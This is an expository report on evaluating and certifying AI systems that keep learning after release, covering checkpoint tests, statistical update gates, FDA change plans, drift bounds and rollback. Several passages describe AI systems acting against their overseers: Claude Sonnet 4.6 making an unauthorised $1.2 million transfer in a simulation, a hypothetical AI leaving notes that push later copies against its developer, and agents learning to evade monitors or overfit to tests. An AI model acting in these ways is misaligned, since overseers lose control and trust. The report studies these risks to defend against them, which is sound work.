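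Real systems could develop persistent patterns of behaviour, or attractors, for several reasons. What an agent has stored influences what it retrieves, and therefore what it stores next. Weight training can settle into many different solutions, and a long conversation can lock in a way of responding. Users can strengthen the pattern by rewarding the behaviour they have come to expect, while randomness may free a system from a weak attractor. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) provides a toy example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly generated words, and both reached "ATTITUDE" within two steps from any starting word. An evaluator would find that attractor immediately, but the dangerous ones are harder to find because only unusual histories lead to them.

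An evaluator can demonstrate chaos with one pair of copies that drift apart from almost identical states, or another attractor with one copy that settles somewhere new. Ruling out either problem would require a result that holds for every state the system could reach, which sampling can't provide. In the worked example, none of the 100 billing clerks' copies crossed the limit, but if the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no crossings would still be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 600,000 billing clerks, a 3% rate would mean 18,000 copies crossing the limit. Simulating more copies would narrow this uncertainty, but only for users who resemble the simulated ones.

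Attackers make both problems worse because they can search for inputs that no ordinary user would try. The harmful behaviour may then persist long after the attack ends.

### Remedies and objections

Nobody yet knows how common these problems are in real products, so Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting with today's memory features and agents. Developers could then use the results to build systems that are easier to assess, though all the measures described here are voluntary. An update rule might make differences between copies shrink over time. A system could stop accumulating experience at the point where forecasts become unreliable, or a circuit breaker could pause or reverse learning when the monitor can no longer predict the system. Rewarding curiosity would help a system visit states that a simulation might miss, but make it harder to forecast. Rewarding it for avoiding surprises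 would do the opposite, and might leave it stuck in a bad state.

One objection is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be true and reply that only experiments can settle the question. But by their own reasoning, experiments can reveal these problems in a design but can't rule them out. To rule them out, a developer would also need a mathematical guarantee about the update rule.

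Their argument that output filters are not enough is more convincing. Developers tune filters and monitors to the version they release. As the system learns, these safeguards may block requests it can now handle safely, miss new kinds of failure, or detect a new capability only when the system uses it.

Evaluators already fine-tune models and try to provoke bad behaviour before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this has a similar aim, but these tests don't use information about what a particular deployed copy has experienced. Researchers in traditional online learning can test a system fully after each step, but they study a few well-defined tasks, whereas a general assistant has an enormous range of tasks and a different history for each user. Another objection is that users can already build new scaffolds around a model, so nobody can test every possible agent before release.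 Pacchiardi and colleagues see this as another reason to test trajectories, since many of those agents also learn.

The essay *angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends trajectory testing, among other projects, but predicts strong complications. It also warns that tests for learning agents can help developers improve the capabilities the tests measure.

### Checkpoint testing in a simulated market

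In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out the pause-and-test part of this programme. Their agents trade in a simulated market based on public price data. The model stays fixed, but each agent can update its store after each of five learning episodes. The researchers copy the store before the first episode and after every update, then test the frozen copies on held-out episodes. In some markets the agent's trades affect later prices, which creates a simple feedback loop.

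The study compares ten configurations: a stateless baseline, an agent that keeps its recent history in context, three types of memory, and five methods of writing and revising skills. It uses three kinds of learning sequence:

- All five episodes share one market pattern. The tests use either similar markets or markets with different opponents or a different presentation of the data.
- Two episodes share a pattern and three unrelated episodes follow, to test whether later learning damages the first lesson.
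- The pattern reverses after three episodes, so the agent has to correct its rule.

The score is the agent's return minus penalties for breaking trading limits, apparently in percentage points. All figures in the table are relative to the stateless baseline, and a negative figure in the "loss" column means that the agent lost less than the baseline did:

| What the agent kept | Gain in similar markets | Gain in changed markets | Loss after unrelated learning | Correction after reversal |
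|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history | 0.54 | −0.06 | −0.69 | 0.02 |
| Lessons from single episodes | 0.17 | 0.16 | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| Rules based on one episode | −0.46 | −0.17 | −0.31 | 0.72 |
| Rules based on two episodes | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.26 | −0.18 |
| Skills (SkillOpt) | 0.76 | −0.27 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Skills (SkillBoost) | 1.60 | 0.54 | −0.21 | 0.28 |
| Skills (SkillX) | 0.25 | −0.09 | −0.66 | 0.19 |
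| Skills (Trace2Skill) | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.48 | 0.23 |
| Skills (SkillGrad) | 0.56 | −0.38 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

Seven of the nine learning agents beat the baseline in similar markets, but only four did in changed ones. SkillBoost, which tests several candidate skills before saving one, did best in both, though its gain fell by two thirds when the market changed.

Only SkillOpt lost more of its earlier performance than the baseline. The baseline had nothing to forget, yet its score fell between the two tests in 23.6% of cases, so much of the apparent forgetting must be run-to-run variation. SkillOpt's score fell slightly less often (20.8%), but its average drop was 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the baseline. Lin and colleagues emphasize that large losses are concentrated in a minority of sequences. This is a good reason to look beyond averages, but the baseline's losses are concentrated too,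 so learning can't be the only cause.

No agent reliably learned to correct an outdated rule, since no effect remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The intermediate tests still helped interpret the averages. The agent with rules based on one episode made the largest correction, but it had started 0.63 points below the baseline and finished only 0.09 above it. SkillBoost was 0.38 points above the baseline after one update, then lost that lead after the next.

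Two smaller experiments suggest that forecasting would be difficult. When the team gave SkillOpt the same five episodes in reverse order, its result changed from 5.6 points above the baseline to 3.9 below. SkillBoost's changed from 0.2 points below to 5.9 above. These results suggest that a sandbox has to vary the order of experiences as well as their content, and even five episodes have 120 possible orders. They aren't evidence of chaos, because the comparisons rest on few runs and reversing the order is a large change.

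In the other experiment, the researchers tested one finished SkillBoost store 50 times in each of two markets. It beat the baseline in 43 runs in a familiar kind of market but did worse than the baseline in 48 runs in a changed one. SkillBoost stores improved results in changed markets on average, so a favourable average is weak evidence about how any single copy will perform.

Even predicting the effect of the next update was hard. The researchers compared the tests an agent can use to decide whether to save an update with results on held-out episodes, and the two agreed only about 56% of the time. Stricter rules for accepting updates cut the rate of harmful ones from 12.4% to 6.2%, mainly because the agent saved fewer updates of any kind.

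Lin and colleagues didn't build a forecasting monitor or test responses to harmful requests, and five updates are few compared with what a system might go through in months of use. Even so, their main experiments used 1.84 billion tokens, which would cost about 36,000 yuan (roughly $5,000) at list price. Simulating months of work for thousands of copies would cost far more.

### Synthetic memories and real histories

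Evaluators could avoid most of that work by writing a large store of notes directly and giving it to the system, without simulating the sessions that would have produced it. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that such a store could be as large as a real one but might lack its history. A synthetic store hasn't gone through the selection that happens in real use, where an agent reads old notes, acts on them and writes new ones, so some ideas spread while others disappear.

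Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that occasionally disapproves of how its developer handles AI welfare and leaves a note encouraging later copies to do something about it. If later copies strengthen the note, a rare inclination could become a lasting goal. Suppose such a note first appears in one session out of 10,000. A synthetic store based on 1,000 sessions would have about a 90% chance of containing no such note. Even a store that contained one would not show what happens after many copies have read and rewritten it.

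A counter-argument in the Alignment Forum discussion of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* is that selection among text memories is probably weaker and more benign than selection during reinforcement learning. On this view, if training hasn't produced power-seeking values, ordinary use is unlikely to do so. The argument is less convincing if the developer works hard to prevent scheming during training and does nothing about it afterwards.

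Experiments described in earlier sections suggest that whether a synthetic store reveals a problem depends on the type of failure. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that most of the increase in privacy and other violations remained after they shuffled past interactions, so a synthetic store with realistic content might reveal those problems. In Liang and colleagues' tests, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without permission much more often when given its own note than when given a transcript of the same events. Evaluators who filled a store with transcripts would have underestimated the risk from that model's notes. Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that the order of events can matter.

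A useful check would be to let some copies build their stores through long use, write synthetic stores of the same size and content, and see whether safety tests give the same results for both. Redwood Research also suggests asking the newly trained model to help write stores that contain harmful ideas, then testing whether those ideas spread. This uses the model while it is still at its assessed snapshot, before those ideas have influenced it.

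Automated tools can already test a model in thousands of scenarios, and adding a large memory store to each would raise the cost, even if synthetic stores proved realistic. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies may test without simulating real use. It is cautiously optimistic that this will be enough for systems with readable text memories and sufficiently bounded updates. Sampling deployed copies would avoid the realism problem, but it can only start after release.

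### Why filtering training data offers less assurance

Developers can try to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject through pretraining data filtering, which removes relevant material from the text used in its initial training. The essay on continual learning cites a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues as evidence that filtering is currently the strongest defence against people who fine-tune a model to make it harmful.

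Its value depends on the model continuing to lack the missing knowledge. A model with frozen weights can already read the missing material if a user supplies it, but according to the essay, it can absorb and combine only a limited amount within its context. A system that learns in use can collect the same material over months, and in the SEAL experiments a model even put some new facts into its weights.

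A second filter could screen what the system learns from after release. But an attacker could teach the system one item at a time, which would be much harder to detect than an attempt through ordinary fine-tuning, where the company can inspect a customer's whole dataset at once.

Filtering would still have some value, because it can influence a model's propensities early in training and an attacker would have to find and supply the removed material. Evaluators could measure how much protection remains by giving that material to sandboxed copies of the model and recording how quickly their dangerous-capability scores rise.

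The same weakness applies to information about deceiving overseers. A developer might remove descriptions of scheming strategies from the training data, but an agent could come across them while working and remember them. It might also learn how the latest monitoring systems work and how to avoid them. The essay suggests switching off learning for selected inputs and outputs, which would work only if the developer can recognize dangerous material when it arrives.

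## Approving the learning process instead of one trained model

Simulated use can't rule out bad states that no simulated copy entered. A developer could also gate every update, so that it takes effect only if the updated system passes a fixed test. The assessor would then approve the update rule and the gate together. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves planned changes to medical software in roughly this way. For general-purpose AI, the statistics are demanding but manageable, and deciding what the gate should test for is harder.

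### Two kinds of certificate

An assessor who issues a *snapshot certificate* vouches only for the snapshot that passed the tests. With a *process certificate*, the assessor vouches for an update rule, claiming that every system the rule produces will pass, with a stated probability and under stated conditions.

Let x_k be the system after its kth update, and let g measure how far a system is over some limit, so that zero or less is acceptable. For a coding assistant, g might be the share of harmful requests it carries out, minus 5%. The process certificate is then the claim that

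$$\Pr\big(g(x_k) \le 0 \text{ for every } k\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where δ is the risk of failure that the assessor accepts, such as 0.05. The words "for every k" make this much stronger than a promise about any single update.

If everyone uses the same weights, there is one sequence of systems to test, but if each of a million users has a private memory, there are a million. A δ of 0.05 for each sequence would then allow 50,000 copies to cross the limit. A smaller δ would reduce that number, but the developer would still have to test a million different systems. Process certificates therefore suit a shared model such as Cursor's Composer better than the private memories in most people's assistants.

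### Proof before each change

The strictest version replaces the test with a proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. As Darzi and colleagues summarise the idea, the machine accepts a rewrite only after it has proved that the rewrite has higher expected utility. In symbols, it replaces its program p with p′ only if

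$$\mathcal{A} \vdash \; \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{switch to } p'] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{keep } p \text{ and go on searching}]$$

Here u is the machine's total future reward, 𝔼 is an expected value, and ⊢ means "proves". The axioms 𝒜 describe the hardware, the starting program and the machine's surroundings. The right-hand side includes the option of searching for longer, so the machine doesn't have to take the first small improvement it finds. If the axioms are true, every accepted change increases the expected reward, and no risk of error builds up over a thousand changes.

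A Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, u. But nobody can write true axioms about how users will behave, and proving anything useful about the behaviour of a model with billions of weights is far beyond current methods. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some real improvements cannot be proved, so the machine would forgo them. Higher utility implies greater safety only if u includes safety. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark tests instead of proofs, which makes the idea possible to build but means the system may accept a bad change.

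### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a statistical guarantee instead. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The algorithm a receives data D and returns a solution a(D), such as a trained model. As before, g measures unacceptable behaviour and δ is the accepted risk. The probability refers to the random draw of the data. If a thousand developers each collected their own data and ran the algorithm with δ set to 0.05, we should expect at most about 50 of them to get an unacceptable model. The other models may still misbehave sometimes, up to the limit built into g.

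A typical Seldonian algorithm splits D in two, using one part to choose a candidate and the other to calculate an upper limit for g with confidence 1 − δ. If the upper limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and a learning system could then keep its current version. Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on predicting students' grades without bias against either sex, and on setting insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes.

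This guarantee doesn't depend on how the candidate was produced. An assessor doesn't need to understand why a model's weights changed, because the result is tested on the second part of the data. This is a large advantage when the learner is a neural network.

The usual confidence limits hold only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet later. Take an assistant that carries out 20% of harmful requests about network security and 2% of all other harmful requests. If network security makes up 1% of the harmful requests it gets, its overall rate is about 2.2%. If that share grows to 20%, the rate rises to 5.6%, above the 5% limit, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Learning systems are especially exposed to such shifts because people change what they ask for as an assistant improves. The random-sample assumption also fails when attackers look for requests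 that the test left out.

### An error budget for many updates

A Seldonian guarantee covers one run of the algorithm, while a learning system may update hundreds of times. Suppose a coding assistant carries out 3% of harmful requests at release, and the limit is 5%. After each update, the developer draws a fresh sample of n harmful requests and accepts the update if the assistant carries out no more than 3% of them. An updated assistant whose true rate is above 5% can pass only if the sample makes it look at least two percentage points better than it is. A theorem called Hoeffding's bound limits the chance of that:

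$$\Pr(\text{wrong pass}) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.02$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.02²), or about 3,700 requests.

That is enough for one update. If 50 harmful updates reach the gate and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. With ten harmful updates, it is 40%. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, 50 updates take about ten days.

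The developer can avoid this by treating δ as a budget and spending less of it on each successive test. One rule allows the test at update k an error of at most

$$\delta_k = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the allowances add up to exactly δ, no matter how long the system runs. The chance of at least one wrong pass can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the rule works even if the updates aren't independent. With δ at 5%, the sample has to grow like this:

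| Test | Permitted error | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One test, no later updates | 5% | 3,700 |
| Update 1 | 3.0% | 4,400 |
| Update 2 | 0.76% | 6,100 |
| Update 10 | 0.030% | 10,100 |
| Update 50 | 0.0012% | 14,100 |
| Update 1,752 (a year at Composer's pace) | 0.000001% | 23,000 |

The number of requests needed for each test rises slowly, by about 1,700 whenever the number of updates doubles. Testing the first 50 updates on fresh samples would take about 590,000 requests in total. A developer who knows in advance that there will be exactly 50 updates can give each an equal allowance of 0.1%, which reduces the total to about 430,000. The budget has to cover every test, including those that end in rejection.

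Real tests could need fewer requests or more. Hoeffding's bound doesn't take into account that the rates here are low. Chernoff's bound, which is sharper here, cuts 3,700 requests to about 600 and 14,100 to about 2,300. On the other hand, an unchanged assistant still has a true rate of 3%, so it would fail this gate about half the time. Raising the pass mark to 4% would mostly fix that, but it would also halve the margin for error, which would require samples four times as large under Hoeffding's bound.

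### Comparing each version with the original

A gate that compares each version only with its predecessor can let small declines in safety add up to a large one. If it allows the share of harmful requests the model carries out to rise by half a percentage point per update, 50 updates could take that share from 3% to 28%, and every update would pass even with perfect measurements. If the gate compares each version with the original snapshot and keeps the same tolerance, the total rise can't exceed half a point.

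Chen and colleagues separate two questions that correspond to these comparisons. The local question is what a single update changes. The longitudinal question is whether a series of choices, each acceptable when the system made it, adds up to drift.

Comparing each update with its predecessor, as well as with the original, is still worthwhile. An assistant's failure rate might fall from 3% to 1% over 20 updates, then jump back to 3% at the next. The assistant would pass a comparison with the original, but the sudden loss suggests that something has gone wrong.

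### Using one test set again and again

Hoeffding's bound assumes that the test requests had no influence on the system being tested. New requests for every update would satisfy this assumption, but they are expensive, especially if experts have to write them.

Reusing one set of test requests lets those requests influence the system being tested. If a developer trains 100 versions of an assistant, each with a true rate of 5%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 requests, the best will appear to carry out only about 3.3% through luck alone. A long series of updates has a similar effect, because the gate is more likely to pass changes that happen to suit those 1,000 requests. A learning system may also learn from the test directly if the requests or the scores enter its store. Lin and colleagues' trading agents showed how unreliable such tests can be even over a few updates.

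Reuse is safer if the learner gets very little information back. Say the developer seals the test set and reports only "pass" or "fail". Fifty such verdicts can lead the learner to fewer than 2⁵⁰ different systems, and a single calculation can cover them all:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2^{50}/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \approx 47{,}000$$

One sealed set of 47,000 requests could then be used to test all 50 updates, instead of 590,000 fresh requests. The guarantee ends after the fiftieth verdict, or earlier if the requests leak in any way other than through the verdicts.

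### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs to make a new submission to the FDA before significantly changing an authorised medical device. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) reports a median review time of 162 days for machine-learning devices authorised in 2024. At its current pace, Cursor would produce nearly 800 versions of Composer in that time.

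A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer seek approval for specified future changes along with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the EU's AI Act has a related rule for changes that a provider has planned in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts that a plan should contain, and the 2025 edition keeps them.

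The first part, the *description of modifications*, lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. It also states how often updates are expected, whether every device will get the same change or each hospital its own, and whether a person will make the change or software will make it automatically. FDA calls automatic changes continuous learning. It recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and for automatic changes it suggests setting boundaries on the range of updates.

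The second part is the *modification protocol*, which explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks and statistical tests in advance. The test data must stay separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. It also asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about that data through repeated testing. If a change misses its pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and drops the change. The manufacturer may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

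The third part, the *impact assessment*, compares the benefits and risks of each change on its own. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what they do together, because two changes that are harmless separately could cause trouble in combination.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device will generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. The law also limits drift from one product to the next. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before the planned changes, although it can use a changed version that FDA has cleared in a later submission.

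These plans include most of the safeguards required by the arithmetic. The main difference from a process certificate is that FDA recommends statistical tests for each change but gives no formula for dividing one error budget across a long series of changes. That omission matters little for a few planned changes a year, but it would matter a great deal at Composer's pace.

### An authorised plan in use

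Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*.

Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two networks' results. The plan required version 2 to meet the same minimum standards as version 1, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. (Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the software identifies as having it, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it identifies as not having it.) The plan also required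 evidence that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

The team tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Version 2 gave three more correct results among the 83 patients with the disease and three more among the 217 without it. The margin of error for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so version 2 passed comfortably but may be no better than version 1.

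Because a ten-point margin is wide, it is important that every new version is compared with version 1. If each version only had to come within ten points of its predecessor, and there were no separate minimum of 30%, sensitivity could fall from 41% to about 1% in four updates.

Results from the same 300 patients had also supported the authorisation of version 1. None of these patients appeared in the training data, and testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. Reusing them for a single planned change is probably harmless. But if IMVARIA also tested versions 3 to 10 on them, it would gradually select versions that suit those patients.

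Fibresolve's update is also very different from continuous learning. People designed one change in advance, trained the updated model on existing data and tested it once. The plan did not have to cover a system that changed in response to its users.

### Few plans, and little sign of continuous learning

Most manufacturers don't use these plans. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 (16.7%) of the 168 machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports a similar finding from a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues covering 2023 to 2025.

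Probably few plans allow continuous learning, though there seems to be no published count. More than 1,500 machine-learning devices had FDA authorisation or clearance by June 2026, and *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after release, describes marketed devices as generally locked once approved. FDA will consider plans with automatic updates but acknowledges that they are more complex. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". Medical regulation is therefore a strong precedent for approving planned changes, but not for approving systems that learn by themselves.

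Aviation regulators have been more cautious still. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, but not learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats them as separate problems for safety assurance.

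The amount of testing required helps explain the caution. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take over 300 years to complete those hours. If approval depended only on this kind of testing, the manufacturer would have to repeat the whole test after every update.

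### Drift bounds

A gate checks an update after the system has made it, whereas a bounded update rule limits the change in advance. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests a *drift bound* of this kind, with automatic re-evaluation if the system changes too much. He notes that this and his other proposals are not fully developed.

The difficulty is choosing what to measure. Software can calculate how far the weights have moved, but a small movement can have a large effect on behaviour. The size of a memory file is no better a measure, because a single short note changed behaviour substantially in Liang and colleagues' tests.

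A bound on behaviour is more meaningful. For a given request, let P(y) be the probability that the updated system gives reply y, and Q(y) the probability that the original would have given it. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures the difference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between the two systems' replies to a request is zero if they respond identically. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any type of reply, such as a refusal, can differ between them by at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the change in the refusal rate for that request to ten percentage points.

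This guarantee holds only for requests where someone has established the divergence, and small differences add up in long replies. An average divergence of 0.0001 per token adds up to 0.1 over a thousand tokens, which would allow the refusal rate to move by 22 percentage points. A tight bound on every request would also prevent useful learning. For example, after a shop changes its returns policy, its assistant should give an answer that it would almost never have given before. The developer could apply the bound only to harmful requests, but someone would then have to choose those requests, as they would for a gate.

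Barez considers setting limits on the model's internal structure instead. If researchers knew which 50 features inside a model implement refusal, they could check those features after every batch of updates. This would take less work than testing thousands of prompts, and it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. The checks would require reliable methods for tracking these features during training, which researchers don't yet have.

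### Fixed components and rollback

Barez also proposes splitting a system into a stable part that holds its safety behaviours and a part that learns. Training an adapter on top of frozen weights doesn't achieve this, because the adapter still affects refusals.

The separation is more convincing where ordinary software controls an action. A payment program that rejected unverified accounts would have stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6's $1.2 million transfer in Liang and colleagues' simulation, regardless of what the agent had learned. Ordinary software can't easily determine whether a written explanation of a software flaw will help a defender or an attacker, so fixed controls are better at limiting an agent's actions than the information it gives people.

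Fibresolve uses a modest form of separation. Version 2 still contains version 1 and uses it for patients without a lung capacity measurement. The update therefore changed nothing for 29 of the 300 patients.

Rollback is the simplest remedy to specify. The operator keeps a copy of an approved snapshot and restores it if something goes wrong. FDA asks whether manufacturers have criteria for rolling back. If the operator restores the complete snapshot, they don't have to trace every note or skill that the agent derived from a bad memory, but they lose anything useful the agent has learned since. The detailed update logs that Barez recommends would help the operator choose the latest version from before the trouble began, and so lose less of what the agent has learned.

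Restoring a snapshot doesn't recall emails the agent has already sent or remove notes it copied to other systems. If the users and the update rule stay the same, the agent may learn the same bad habit again. The operator also has to notice the problem first, which is hardest when the change is slow. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual degradation, because such degradation doesn't count as a reportable event.

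### Why dangerous capabilities are harder to specify

All of these methods depend on someone writing down what counts as unacceptable. For Fibresolve this is fairly easy. The software looks for one disease in a defined group of patients, and the developer can count its errors because surgical tissue supported the correct diagnosis for 94.7% of patients in the study.

The ability to help with a cyberattack has no comparable standard. For a capability, g would have to reflect the best result that anyone could get from the system with any prompt, tool or scaffold. A test measures only what the evaluators managed to get. The agents in SkillsBench, for example, could do one network security task only with the right skills. Testing them without those skills on 14,000 similar tasks would have given a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Larger samples reduce random error, but they don't make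 up for weak elicitation.

Medical plans also assume that improvement is welcome. FDA accepts changes that maintain or improve a device's safety or effectiveness, so the manufacturer can set a minimum score and let the device exceed it. For a dangerous capability, the developer needs a maximum score, and ordinary learning may bring the system closer to it. When Barez's hypothetical CodeBot gets better at finding flaws in its users' code, it probably also gets better at exploiting flaws in other people's code.

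Retraining can also produce abilities that nobody planned. FDA gives the hypothetical example of a hospital monitor that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it to detect instability more reliably and finds that it can now also predict instability. The plan didn't include this ability or a way to test it, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can add prediction to the device's approved uses. The approval process works in this example because the manufacturer noticed the new ability and wanted to advertise it. A developer has no similar commercial reason to check whether an AI assistant is becoming more capable of fraud.

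A device's changes must also stay within its intended use, which limits what the assessor has to consider. A general assistant has no such limit. Relatedly, Chen and colleagues note that passing any gate on an agent's updates shows compliance with the controls in place at that step, but those controls may omit some of what users or the system require.

Process certificates are therefore most realistic for propensities that evaluators can measure by counting, such as how often an assistant carries out a defined class of harmful requests or deletes files without asking. For dangerous capabilities, a more modest rule seems feasible. If a system's score on any monitored capability exceeds the original snapshot's by more than a set amount, the system stops learning until evaluators have fully retested it.

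## Reassessing learning systems while they are in use

A rule that stops a system from learning once its score rises too far works only if somebody keeps measuring the score. Nobody can fully test every copy after every step, so developers and outside evaluators have to choose which copies to test and when. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists when to test among the questions that practitioners have not settled.

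*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers models that predict how a machine's surroundings will change, uses the term *assurance renewal* for deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a system that has changed. A system may adapt well to its work and still become less safe, so evaluators have to test safety separately.

### Testing a copy

Suppose evaluators want to know whether six months of use have made a company's coding assistant better at writing exploits. They copy the assistant with its whole memory store, including any files or connected accounts that the memory draws on. They switch off learning in the copy and connect it to simulated tools, so that it can't send real emails. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents that had access to passwords, they used unique, made-up passwords, then ran a text search of each agent's replies, files and tool logs to see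 whether it had leaked any.

The evaluators give the same tasks to three versions of the assistant (the scores are invented):

| Version | Exploit-writing score |
|---|---|
| Release snapshot | 20 |
| Today's assistant with everything it has learned wiped | 26 |
| Today's assistant with its store | 41 |

The assistant has gained 21 points since release, but only 15 come from what this copy has learned. The other six appear even in the wiped version, so they must come from something the developer changed, such as a new tool in the scaffold. If the assistant also updates its weights, wiping it means restoring the original weights too. A fourth version, with the new weights and an empty store, would separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of the store.

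Each version of a learning system needs several test runs, because scores can vary from run to run. In their market study, Lin and colleagues also tested each learning agent with its store switched off. Switching off the store barely changed SkillOpt's scores, even though they differed from those of the separate baseline. An agent without its store should behave like the baseline, so part of the difference between SkillOpt and the baseline is probably run-to-run noise.

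The assistant can continue to learn if its scores are within limits that the evaluators set beforehand. Otherwise, the developer can restrict it by stopping new memories or removing a tool. For agents whose weights change, *angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests an untested restriction that works during a task. The release version would take over the writing once the learned version's text had diverged too far from what the release version would have produced.

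The developer can also roll the assistant back if someone has kept dated copies of its memory store. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, few studies address rollback or secure deletion of agent memory, and agents often drop dates and sources when they summarise their notes. Without those details, nobody can tell which notes came after the last good test.

Rolling back too readily discards useful learning, a loss that a safety record won't show. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), which studies how embodied agents such as robots accept updates, points out that a gate that rejects every update can have no harmful updates on record even though the learner makes no progress. A developer who restores the old store at every alarm would have an equally clean record, so it's worth counting the useful learning lost in each rollback.

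### Why the copy must not learn

A learning system can learn from the tests used to assess it. In the slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan warns that models may overfit to repeated evaluations, especially if the models pick up feedback implicitly.

Learning can distort even a single test. Suppose evaluators send 40 requests for malware to a copy of a customer's assistant, and the copy saves its first few refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that stored refusals make an agent more careful, so the later answers would come from a more cautious assistant than the one the customer uses. If the copy complied at first, its later answers could shift the other way. The average over all 40 requests would then not represent the assistant at any point in the test. Testing the customer's live assistant would be worse, because it would leave 40 malware requests in the customer's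 memory store.

Switching learning off means blocking changes to the store, the weights and the scaffold, while still letting the copy read what it has stored. The evaluators also need to clear the context between questions and keep the requests and scores out of any data the developer later trains on. Afterwards they delete the copy.

Tests on a frozen copy measure what the assistant can do now, but a determined user could teach the assistant more during a long project. Evaluators can estimate how much more by letting a second disposable copy keep learning, as in the simulated histories that some researchers propose running before release.

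### Calendar, experience or measured change

The developer can schedule the tests in three ways:

| When to test | What someone must log | What the schedule misses | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On fixed dates, such as every 90 days | The versions of the model and scaffold, and a copy of the store, on each date | Rapid change in heavily used copies | An outside evaluator with access to the current system |
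| After a fixed amount of experience, such as 200 sessions or 50 updates | Sessions, stored items and updates for each copy | A single influential session soon after a test | The developer, or a company that runs its own agents |
| When a measurement changes | Regular readings of behaviour or internal state, and their values at release | Changes in anything that nobody measures | Mainly the developer |

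Fixed dates are easiest for an outsider to check, but they don't account for how heavily each copy is used or how often it is updated. In 90 days, an assistant that gets five questions a day has 450 interactions, while an agent that handles 2,000 requests a day has 180,000. Cursor Tab, whose update cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025, could go through more than 1,000 cycles in that time. A user who knows the date can also delete incriminating notes beforehand, so unannounced tests are safer where users might have something to hide.

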